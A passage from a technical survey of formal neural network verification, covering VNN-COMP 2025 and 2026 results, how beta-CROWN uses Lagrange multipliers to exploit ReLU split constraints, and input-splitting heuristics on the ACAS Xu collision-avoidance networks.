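This early discarding is the bounding step that NNV's exact mode lacks. The tool paper *nnenum* reports that in the first international competition, held in 2020, nnenum beat all other tools on the ACAS Xu networks, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

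Factors other than bounding also contribute to such differences. Earlier in 2020, Bak and colleagues had made pure enumeration more than a hundred times faster than in NNV's original implementation while still exploring the same set of pieces. Their version solved all 180 queries for four ACAS Xu properties, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. One of their changes was to switch from breadth-first to depth-first search, which raised the number of queries solved within the ten-minute limit from about 90 to about 120. The gain came mainly from queries with a counterexample, where depth-first search can reach a violating leaf early. When the property held, both orders took a similar time because both had to visit every leaf.

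### The 2025 competition as a census

At VNN-COMP, the annual competition, the organisers ask each team to describe its own tool, so the reports also survey the field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues list seven entrants in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which made 1,600 the maximum for the 16 benchmarks of the regular track. In 2026 the maximum was 2,400, for 24 benchmarks.

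| Tool | What it splits | How it bounds | 2025 place (score) | 2026 place (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs or ReLUs | linear bound propagation with optimised slopes and extra constraints; MILP for small networks | 1 (1,566.9) | 1 (2,344.0) |
| NeuralSAT | ReLUs, with clause learning | an over-approximation of the network, with an LP solver | 2 (1,430.2) | 4 (1,725.5) |
| PyRAT | inputs on small networks, ReLUs on larger ones | several kinds of zonotope | 3 (1,228.4) | 3 (1,813.6) |
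| CORA | inputs and ReLUs together | zonotopes | 4 (987.2) | 6 (1,055.5) |
| NNV | ReLUs in layer order, in exact mode only | star sets, first approximate, then exact | 5 (796.4) | 5 (1,149.5) |
| nnenum | ReLUs | zonotopes, star sets and some linear bound propagation | 6 (740.3) | 11 (489.3) |
| SobolBox | nothing | no valid lower bound | 7 (593.3) | 12 (450.8) |

In competition, NNV first sampled inputs to find a counterexample, then tried increasingly tight approximations, and used exact enumeration last, where feasible. For larger networks, it also had a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. Answers from that method are not proofs, so NNV's score does not measure complete verification alone.

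SobolBox falls outside the branch-and-bound framework. It spreads sample points over the input box and improves the most extreme ones by local optimisation. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it reports that the property holds. Sampling gives only an upper bound on the minimum, so this is not a proof, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

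The scoring hardly reflects this distinction. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count "holds" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 1,122 "holds" answers in 2025, more than PyRAT's 1,074.

Because rounding differs between machines, Kaulen and colleagues also rescored the results, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. SobolBox's incorrect answers rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19, and NNV dropped behind nnenum into sixth place. NNV's 19 answers may still be correct, because a property can hold by less than a millionth. For 2026, the organisers ruled that a counterexample valid only within a tolerance could no longer count against a tool that answered "holds".

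### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July, and Ladner and colleagues published the full report in November. α,β-CROWN won again, having taken every title from 2021 to 2025 according to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. A newcomer, Vibecheck, finished close behind with 2,278.6 points, solving 3,108 queries to the winner's 3,164. Members of the nnenum team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines star sets and zonotopes with linear bound propagation, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. nnenum itself ran without a graphics processor and finished eleventh. The organisers marked 58 of its answers as incorrect, and for each one it lost as many points as 15 correct answers earned.

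SuperSimple, another new entrant, does no splitting. It runs a gradient-based search for counterexamples, then tries two forms of linear bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. It computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

This suggests that splitting matters much more for proofs than for counterexamples, but splitting is not the only difference between the tools. SuperSimple ran on ordinary processors, and α,β-CROWN also uses other techniques. The choice of queries also favours splitting, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify from two sets of image classifier queries. On one of these sets, CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties.

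Agate took the opposite approach. It used interval arithmetic, the loosest bound, but split the inputs. A bug in its counterexample output reduced its total score to zero but did not affect its proofs. On ACAS Xu, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple proved 54, while the three best tools each proved 139. On these small networks, many splits with a loose bound therefore proved more properties than a tighter bound with no splits, though Agate had the advantage of a graphics processor.

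A ranking also doesn't show which queries each tool solves. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers. On ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, the five tools that ran without graphics processors solved 1,913 of 2,500 queries between them, but only 42 were solved by all five. König found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN had competitive scores on fully connected networks but each solved many queries that the other did not. In 2026, nnenum and six other tools still solved all 62 queries in a benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts.

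### Which entrants are branch-and-bound

Six of the thirteen tools in 2026 use the term in their own descriptions: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, Agate, and two further newcomers, Bright and ACT. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT did.

Another five tools can be interpreted as branch-and-bound. nnenum splits ReLUs and uses over-approximations to discard pieces, so it does branch-and-bound without using the name. CORA splits and encloses the outputs of each part, although it also shrinks the input region around possible violations. NeuralSAT is presented as an SMT solver, but the argument that Bunel and colleagues made for Planet also applies to it. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, fit least well because they split only in their exact mode. SobolBox and SuperSimple are outside the framework because they do not split and cannot guarantee an answer.

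Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did in 2025, that the best tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound framework. The top two tools of 2026 fit this description well. PyRAT, which came third in both years, also uses branch and bound but relies on zonotopes for its bounds, and in 2025 it ran without a graphics processor.

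## β-CROWN: how fixing a ReLU tightens a subproblem

A ReLU split fixes the sign of one pre-activation z. This tightens the relaxation in two ways, but plain linear bound propagation uses only one of them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use both without an LP solver. Its method, β-CROWN, is the core of the competition winner α,β-CROWN.

### The two effects of a split

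First, the split neuron's output is linear in each subproblem, so its triangle relaxation reduces to a line and has no error.

The second effect comes from the new sign constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which excludes every input that puts the neuron in the other phase. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, z is a linear function of the inputs, so the constraint cuts the box along a plane. In deeper layers z is only piecewise linear, so the cut has bends. With fewer inputs left, other neurons may cover a smaller range, and some may become stable. The verifier doesn't need to branch on stable neurons, which *Learning to Split* (2025) describes as a significant saving. Tighter bounds can also reveal combinations of phases that no input produces, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*.

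In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, −s), where s = x1 + x2 and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Fixing a as active (s ≥ 0) therefore makes b inactive.

A verifier finds this out only if it uses the constraint s ≥ 0 when it bounds b. Recomputing b's limits from the input box still gives −4 and 4, because the constraint cuts the square of inputs down to a triangle without narrowing the range of either input. For example, x1 can still be −2 if x2 is 2. *Learning to Split* has a similar toy network, in which one branch of a split yields only the relation x1 ≤ x2 and the other only x1 ≥ x2.

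The largest value of b in the part where a is active shows what is at stake. The true answer is 0. The triangle relaxation gives b ≤ (4 − s)/2, and the resulting bound depends on where the verifier uses the constraint:

- If it drops s ≥ 0 altogether, s can be −4 and the bound is 4.
- If it keeps b's old limits but applies s ≥ 0 when maximising (4 − s)/2, the bound is 2.
- If it first uses s ≥ 0 to lower the upper limit on b's pre-activation to 0, the bound is 0.

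Bunel and colleagues point out that a ReLU split may not improve the bounds in the layers before the split neuron, whereas after an input split, a verifier can easily re-evaluate the bounds in every layer.

### Where linear bound propagation loses the constraint

CROWN's backward pass ends with a linear lower bound g·x + d. The closed formula for its minimum over the box works only because each input can vary independently of the others. A constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 links the inputs, so the formula cannot handle it. CROWN can still replace the split neuron's relaxation with the exact line, but it cannot use the constraint that the split adds.

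*Fast and Complete* (2020) used bound propagation of this kind inside branch-and-bound, with slopes tuned by gradient steps. It reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. But Wang and colleagues explain that its bounds could leave a subproblem undecided even after every ReLU had a fixed phase, so it still needed an LP solver to guarantee an answer.

A network with a single ReLU is enough to show the problem. Let

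f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.25, for x between −1 and 1.

For positive x this equals 0.5x + 0.25, and for negative x it equals −0.5x + 0.25. The minimum is 0.25, at x = 0, so the property f(x) > 0 holds.

At the root, the ReLU has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with its lower line αx, where α is between 0 and 1. This gives

f(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.25,

and the minimum over the box is 0.25 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.25, which proves nothing.

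The verifier now splits the ReLU. In the active part, f(x) is exactly 0.5x + 0.25. Without the constraint x ≥ 0, its minimum over the whole box is −0.25, at x = −1. In the inactive part, f(x) is exactly −0.5x + 0.25, and without the constraint x ≤ 0 its minimum is also −0.25, at x = 1. Both minima lie outside the part they were computed for. The two lines are the same ones that α = 1 and α = 0 gave at the root, so the split has not improved the bound. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the property even though it holds.

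In this example, a verifier could shorten the input box to x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0 because the pre-activation is the input itself, but it could not do this in the two-neuron network.

### One multiplier for each split neuron

β-CROWN moves the sign constraint into the function that it minimises. Suppose the split neuron is in the first hidden layer and has the pre-activation z = w·x + c. In the active part, w·x + c ≥ 0. Multiplying this by any number β ≥ 0 gives a quantity that is never negative on the remaining inputs, so subtracting it from a valid lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

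f(x) ≥ g·x + d − β(w·x + c) = (g − βw)·x + d − βc.

The number β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a standard device in optimisation for replacing a constraint with a term in the objective. The right-hand side is again a linear function of the inputs, so the same formula gives its minimum over a box with centre m and half-widths r_i:

D(β) = (g − βw)·m + d − βc − Σ|g_i − βw_i|r_i.

In the inactive part, w·x + c ≤ 0, so β-CROWN must add β(w·x + c) instead of subtracting it. Both versions reduce to CROWN when β = 0.

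The extra term raises the line at inputs that violate the constraint, including the misleading minimum in the example. It also lowers the line at inputs that strictly satisfy the constraint, so β can be too large as well as too small.

For the one-ReLU network, the active part becomes

f(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x + 0.25,

and the bound is 0.25 − |0.5 − β|. The inactive part has the slope β − 0.5 and therefore the same bound. With β = 0.5 the line is flat, and both parts reach the true minimum.

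| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on f(x) | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Root, α = 0 | −0.5x + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Root, α = 1 | 0.5x + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Root, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Active part, β = 0 | 0.5x + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Active part, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inactive part, β = 0 | −0.5x + 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Inactive part, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A proof doesn't require the best β. Any value strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a positive bound here, and plain gradient ascent from β = 0 in steps of 0.05 reaches this range in six steps.

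D(β) is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Wang and colleagues run 20 steps per subproblem, keeping β nonnegative and adjusting the slopes α of the undecided ReLUs at the same time. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can only make the bound looser.

The table also shows that a slope of 0.5 proves the property without any split. With one input and one ReLU, some slope always gives the exact minimum. A linear function over a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, and the real network can produce all three corners of this relaxation. In larger networks the errors of many ReLUs combine, and even the best slopes may leave the bound below the true minimum. α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the slopes first and uses branch-and-bound only if the bound is still too loose, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor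 Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

### Deeper layers and contradictory splits

For a split neuron in a deeper layer, β enters partway through the backward pass. When the pass reaches that layer, the bound is a weighted sum of the layer's ReLU outputs. Let A be the weight of the split neuron's output. CROWN gives the neuron's pre-activation the coefficient A if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. β-CROWN changes these to A − β for an active neuron and β for an inactive one, then continues towards the inputs as before. Each split neuron has its own β.

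β-CROWN requires only a small change to an existing CROWN program, and for fixed β its running time grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's. Like CROWN, it can bound many subproblems at once on a GPU.

The multipliers also expose splits that contradict each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons have the pre-activations x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. Each ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so both are unstable. If the verifier fixes both as active, x must be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, which is impossible. With the same β for both constraints, β-CROWN subtracts

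β(x − 0.5) + β(−x − 0.5) = −β

from the lower bound. The bound therefore rises by β at every input, and it can rise without limit as β grows. Once it passes zero, the verifier prunes the subproblem. The proof that β-CROWN is complete relies on this behaviour. In practice, 20 steps may be too few to reach zero, and the verifier then wastes time splitting a subproblem that contains no inputs.

### How the bound compares with the LP

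Every LP has a *dual*, a second optimisation problem whose feasible solutions each give a lower bound on the LP's minimum. The best of these bounds equals the minimum. At each node, earlier verifiers solved an LP that combines the triangle relaxation for undecided ReLUs with sign constraints for split ones. Wang and colleagues show that β-CROWN's formula is the dual of this LP, and that the multipliers β are the dual variables of the sign constraints. If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β therefore give the LP's minimum.

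In practice, β-CROWN's bound may be lower than the LP's, because 20 gradient steps may not reach the optimum. It can also be higher, because β-CROWN can improve the intermediate bounds during the optimisation, whereas they are fixed in the LP. Each intermediate bound then comes from its own β-CROWN calculation, with separate values of α and β. For L layers of d neurons, the number of variables grows in proportion to L²d². Wang and colleagues reduce this to L²d by sharing variables among the neurons of a layer. Optimising the intermediate and final bounds together is no longer a concave problem, but the resulting bounds remain valid.

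The full version proved too slow to repeat at every node, however. In its experiments, β-CROWN computed the intermediate bounds once, at the root, and after each split updated only the limits of the split neurons. In the two-neuron network, b would keep its limits of −4 and 4 after a split on a, so the largest value of b would come out as 2 instead of 0. Skipping the other updates loosened the bounds but let the verifier visit many more nodes in the same time, which worked better for most of the networks tested.

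### The experiments of 2021

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small networks (Base, Wide and Deep) that classify colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each network had 100 robustness properties to verify, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that reached the limit.

| Verifier | Branching heuristic | Base | Wide | Deep |
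|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP at every node | BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| *Fast and Complete* | its own | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN | filtered smart branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The LP verifier and the first β-CROWN version both use BaBSR to choose the next ReLU, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. On the Base network, the averages work out to about one branch every 2.3 seconds for the LP verifier and about 2,250 branches per second for β-CROWN. The exact ratio means little, because the LP figures came from earlier work and β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. But hardware alone does not explain the gap, since β-CROWN with filtered smart branching averaged 249 seconds on the Base network using a single processor core.

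These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the multipliers. To measure it, Wang and colleagues switched them off in their own program and kept the optimised slopes. The multipliers cut the average time from 164 to 118 seconds on Base, from 149 to 78 on Wide and from 8.6 to 5.7 on Deep, so the sign constraints made the verifier between 1.4 and 1.9 times faster. That gain is useful but much smaller than the lead over *Fast and Complete* in the table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program beats the original *Fast and Complete* even without the multipliers, because it optimises more slopes and is better implemented overall.

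Salman and colleagues found in 2019 that even the best relaxation of single ReLUs left many images unproved. This barrier also applies to β-CROWN within each subproblem. A separate experiment compared β-CROWN with splits to the triangle LP without them. On one classifier of handwritten digits, the LP proved robustness for 14.0% of 200 test images, at 40 seconds per image, and β-CROWN proved it for 70.5%, at 21 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% were robust. The gain depended heavily on the network. On one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the share rose only from 42.0% to 46.0%, out of a possible 49.5%.

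### What α,β-CROWN has added since

In 2021, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method handled only ReLUs and simple input regions, that it worked only on relatively small models, and that they had tested it only on image classifiers. The verifier has since overcome some of these limitations. According to the α,β-CROWN team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, a component named GenBaB extends branch-and-bound to other nonlinear functions. A sigmoid or a sine has no linear phases to fix, so the verifier instead divides the function's input range into shorter intervals, on which straight lines fit more closely.

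*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how the tool now bounds whole formulas that combine a neural controller with a model of the physical system. These formulas can include products of two variables. For a product xy on a box, two planes lie below the surface, and any weighted average of them is also a valid lower bound, so the weight is a free parameter, like the slope α of a ReLU. The tool still requires a box of inputs. To check a condition on a region of another shape within the box, users ask the tool to prove that every input in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the condition.

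The team has also tightened the bounds with two further components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which supply *cutting planes*. These are linear inequalities that hold throughout a subproblem, and the argument for β works for any such inequality. Cutting planes can link several neurons, so they can rule out combinations of values that the triangle relaxation allows. Other teams' verifiers also build on β-CROWN, including Bright, a newcomer that came seventh in the 2026 competition.

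Zhou and colleagues report that existing implementations still computed intermediate bounds once at the start and then optimised only the final layer. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, was added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 and uses the sign constraints to tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer without a new backward pass. In the two-neuron network, its more exact variant would lower the upper bound on b's pre-activation from 4 to 0 once the verifier fixes a as active.

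## ACAS Xu: splitting the inputs of a collision-avoidance network

β-CROWN needs its multipliers because a ReLU split can leave a region of inputs that is not a box. An input split avoids this problem. Cutting a box along one dimension gives two smaller boxes, so interval arithmetic and plain linear bound propagation work on the parts exactly as they do on the whole. Neither part can be empty, whereas ReLU splits can contradict each other. Much of the early work on input splits used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

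### The networks and one of their properties

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each turn these inputs into five scores, one for each advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

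Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced Reluplex. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The input box contains distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, headings of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) and speeds near the top of the range. For every input in the box, at least one other advisory must have a lower score than "clear of conflict". In canonical form, the output is therefore the largest of the four differences found by subtracting each other score from the "clear of conflict" score.

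MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example program for the 2026 release of MATLAB, checks this property on all 45 networks. It holds for 42. The three networks that violate it are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. Katz and colleagues had left these three out of their tests of property 3. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may be a reasonable answer, so the violations don't necessarily mean the networks are faulty.

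### How one cut tightens many bounds

After an input split, the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds in every layer, starting from the smaller box. In the first hidden layer, a pre-activation z = w·x + c covers an interval of radius Σ|w_k|r_k on a box with half-widths r_k. Halving the box along dimension i raises the lower limit of this interval by |w_i|r_i in one half and reduces the upper limit by the same amount in the other half. The opposite limit in each half does not change.

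The same thing happens to every first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight on input i. One cut can therefore move the limits of many neurons past zero and stabilise them all at once. Deeper layers also benefit because they receive narrower ranges. However, a cut may stabilise no neurons, whereas a ReLU split always stabilises the neuron it splits.

Both outcomes occur in the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, where a = max(0, x1 + x2), b = max(0, −x1 − x2), y = −a − b, and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The table shows the bounds from interval arithmetic when the verifier splits first x1 and then x2 at zero.

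| Box | Upper limit on a | Upper limit on b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

To prove y > −5, the verifier has to split the whole box and both halves, but it can prune all four quarters, so the proof takes seven boxes. In the quarters where x1 and x2 have the same sign, both ReLUs are stable. Where the signs differ, both ReLUs are still unstable, but their ranges are narrow enough for a proof.

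The result depends on cutting x2 the second time. If the verifier cuts only x1, a strip of width w has the lower bound −4 − w. Strips of width 1 have the bound −5, which is just too low to prove y > −5. The verifier therefore needs eight strips of width 0.5 instead of four of width 1, and the search takes 15 boxes instead of seven.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give a general guarantee for their verifier ReluVal, which splits inputs. If a verifier cuts every dimension into N equal pieces, the error of interval arithmetic is at most

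2Lw/N,

where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that depends on the network. Doubling N halves this limit on the error, but with five inputs it multiplies the number of boxes by 2^5 = 32. A good rule for choosing the dimension tries to avoid most of these cuts.

### Four rules for choosing the dimension

**Longest edge.** The simplest rule cuts the dimension with the greatest width:

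i = argmax (u_i − l_i),

where l_i and u_i are the limits on input i. This costs almost nothing, but it ignores the network and depends on the units. In property 7, for example, the distance ranges over 60,760 feet and each angle over about 6.28 radians. Without rescaling, the rule would cut the distance 14 times before it cut either angle once.

**Gradient-based influence.** ReluVal also takes into account how strongly each input can affect the output. The slope of a stable ReLU is known to be 0 or 1, and for an unstable ReLU ReluVal uses the interval from 0 to 1. A backward pass with interval arithmetic then gives a range for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. ReluVal cuts the dimension with the greatest influence, also called its smear value:

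influence of i = (u_i − l_i) · max |∂f/∂x_i|,

where the maximum is over the range of the derivative. (The pseudocode in the paper uses the upper end of the range instead of the largest absolute value, which would undervalue an input that strongly lowers the output.)

The paper gives an example with a distance p between 4 and 6 and an angle q between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2p + 3q and p + q, and the output is the first value minus the second. Both neurons are always active, so the output is p + 2q and the derivatives are exactly 1 and 2. The influence of p is 1 · 2 = 2 and that of q is 2 · 4 = 8, so the rule splits q.

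The property to prove is that the output is at most 20. Interval arithmetic on the whole box gives an upper limit of 22. Cutting q lowers this to 20, which proves the property, while cutting p lowers it only to 21. ReluVal would not need a cut here, because it carries linear functions of the inputs through stable neurons, which gives an upper limit of 16 on the whole box. At unstable neurons it mostly uses constants instead.

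ReluVal also uses the derivatives to avoid some splits. If the range of the derivative with respect to one input excludes zero, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so ReluVal checks just the input's two end values and never needs to split that dimension.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on 15 ACAS Xu properties. The ratio ranged from about 1 for property 2 to more than 24,000 for one of the properties they added. ReluVal had the advantage of running on several processor cores. Choosing which input to split by its influence, rather than splitting the inputs in sequence, reduced the average depth of the search tree by only 10.85% but the running time by up to 96%. This is plausible because each extra level can double the number of boxes.

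*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) argues that the influence rule can be misleading because the limit on the derivative may be very loose, and even if some inputs reach it, they may fill only a tiny part of the box. The error in the output bound comes from the relaxed neurons, so the paper's rule estimates how a cut would change the bounds on those neurons.

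The verifier finds the limits l and u of each hidden neuron by solving LPs with the triangle relaxation. The LP solver also returns a dual variable for each constraint, which gives the rate at which the optimum changes when that constraint moves. These constraints include the faces of the input box. For deeper neurons, the rates must also account for changes in the triangles of earlier layers, so the verifier computes them layer by layer.

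Suppose a cut changes the limit b_i on input i by Δ_i, which moves that face of the box to the centre. The estimated new limits of a neuron are

l′ = l + (dl/db_i)Δ_i, u′ = u + (du/db_i)Δ_i,

and the rule chooses the dimension with the lowest score

L(i) = −Σ max(0, u′) · min(0, l′),

where the sum covers all hidden neurons. A stable neuron adds nothing to it. For an unstable neuron, −u′l′ is twice the area of its triangle, so the rule looks for the cut that leaves the smallest total area.

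Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared this rule with the gradient-based one in the same program, with the same LP bounds and a limit of three hours per network. Shadow prices reduced the running time on eight of the ten properties. The largest gain was on property 3, where the number of boxes fell from 464 to 164 and the time fell by 64%. On property 1, the number of boxes fell only from 5,241 to 4,541. On property 8, it rose from 95 to 245, although only one network was involved. Over all ten properties, six queries reached the time limit with the gradient-based rule and three with shadow prices.

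**Trying every cut.** Bunel and colleagues replace the prediction with a trial. Their verifier BaBSB (the letters SB stand for "smart branching") cuts the box along each dimension in turn and computes a fast lower bound for both halves. It then keeps the cut with the best worse half:

i = argmax min(f_i1, f_i2),

where f_i1 and f_i2 are the bounds on the two halves. The minimum is a natural choice because a proof has to cover both halves, though Bunel and colleagues note that the maximum or the product would also be possible.

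The fast bound comes from work by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It is a form of linear bound propagation in which the two lines around an unstable ReLU are parallel:

uz/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is CROWN's relaxation with α = u/(u − l), and BaBSB bounds each half with the same backward pass and closed formula as CROWN. Each decision requires ten such bounds, two for each of the five inputs, and BaBSB uses them only to choose the cut. It then uses an LP solver to compute the intermediate bounds and the final lower bound on each half.

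The table compares the four rules on half of the two-neuron network's input region, where x1 lies between 0 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 2. The last row uses interval arithmetic instead of the fast bound, because the fast bound would already have proved the property at the root.

| Rule | Score for cutting x1 | Score for cutting x2 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 2 | 4 | higher |
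| Gradient-based influence | 1 · 2 = 2 | 1 · 4 = 4 | higher |
| Shadow prices | 12 or 8, depending on which face moves | 8 or 0, depending on which face moves | lower |
| Trying every cut | −5 | −4 | higher |

All four select x2, and splitting it completes the proof. This network can't distinguish the four because both inputs have the same weights up to a common sign, so only the widths matter. The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks differ in their effects as well as their ranges.

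### The experiment on 188 queries

Bunel and colleagues tested their verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu queries in 2020, with one processor core and two hours per query. Reluplex did best among the earlier tools, solving 149 queries (79.26%). BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, although it averaged almost two seconds per box. BaBSB reached Reluplex's final success rate in about a hundredth of the time. None of the verifiers gave a wrong answer.

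BaBSB differs from Reluplex in almost every component, so this result alone does not show which differences caused the gain. Three other comparisons, involving two simpler verifiers by the same team, help separate the causes. BaB splits the input domain along its longest edge, and reluBaB splits the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. Both use the triangle relaxation and recompute every intermediate bound with an LP solver after each split.

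| Comparison | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BaB and BaBSB | rule for choosing the dimension | BaBSB solved clearly more queries and needed about a tenth as many boxes |
| Planet and reluBaB | intermediate bounds rebuilt after each split | reluBaB was much better |
| reluBaB and BaB | kind of split, with a naive rule for each | little difference |

BaB and BaBSB differ only in the rule for choosing which dimension to split, so theirs is the cleanest comparison. Bunel and colleagues attribute a significant part of the overall gain to this change in rule. The reduction in the number of boxes comes from a subset of 20 queries.

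Rebuilding the bounds also made a large difference, but the comparison with Planet isolates this effect less well, because the two verifiers also differ in their LP solvers and in how they choose ReLUs. A separate test supports the explanation. Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around the point where the output is lowest and computed the lower bound in two ways, either keeping the original relaxation and changing only the input limits, or rebuilding the relaxation for each box. Rebuilding gave much higher bounds, and the advantage was greater on an ACAS Xu network than on a shallower network that predicts vehicle collisions. A verifier that splits the inputs but keeps the old triangle relaxation therefore loses much of the benefit of splitting.

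The small difference between BaB and reluBaB is more surprising, since splitting an input is supposed to tighten bounds throughout the network. One likely reason is that reluBaB gets much of the same benefit from its LPs. It splits neurons in early layers first, and the LP solver then uses the sign constraint from each split whenever it recomputes a bound in a later layer.

BaBSB's lead over Reluplex is therefore not good evidence that these networks require input splits. Bunel and colleagues tested a smart rule for splitting inputs but left BaBSR, their smart rule for splitting ReLUs, out of the tests on small networks. BaBSR uses rougher intermediate bounds, and these networks were small enough that the tightest bounds could be computed in practice.

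### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xu is much easier for today's verifiers. The annual competition uses 186 queries, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Some of these queries originally took days or never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report the results for 2025, when the time limit was 116 seconds per query.

| Tool | What it splits on these networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
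|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs or ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | inputs | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| CORA | inputs and ReLUs together | 137 | 46 | 183 |
| NNV | ReLUs, in exact mode only | 71 | 39 | 110 |

PyRAT, which chooses its input splits with the ReCIPH heuristic, missed only one query. Two tools that split ReLUs missed none, so success on this benchmark no longer depends on the kind of split. The benchmark cannot rank the strongest verifiers, though it can still identify a weak one.

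One response is to make the old queries harder. The Relusplitter benchmark takes queries from ACAS Xu and other sets and rewrites the networks so that some stable neurons become unstable. Each new network computes the same function, so the correct answer stays the same, but a verifier has more undecided phases to handle. ACT, which Ladner and colleagues list as a newcomer for 2026, entered both the original ACAS Xu benchmark and that year's version of Relusplitter.

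Plain input bisection is still used outside the competition. The MathWorks example keeps a queue of boxes and processes up to 8,192 at a time, on a graphics processor if one is available. It runs the network at the centre of each box and tries to prove that the whole box gets the same result. Where this fails, it searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack and then bisects the boxes that remain unproved. The procedure stops after at most 150 rounds.

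This method proves property 1 for all 45 networks. Property 2 uses the same input box, in which the intruder is distant and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. The program finds counterexamples to property 2 for 39 networks, proves it for four and runs out of rounds on two. In 2019, the gradient-based rule and shadow prices both reached the three-hour limit on one of these two, the network for a previous weak right turn and five seconds until the loss of vertical separation. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled property 2 for both networks within the 116-second limit.

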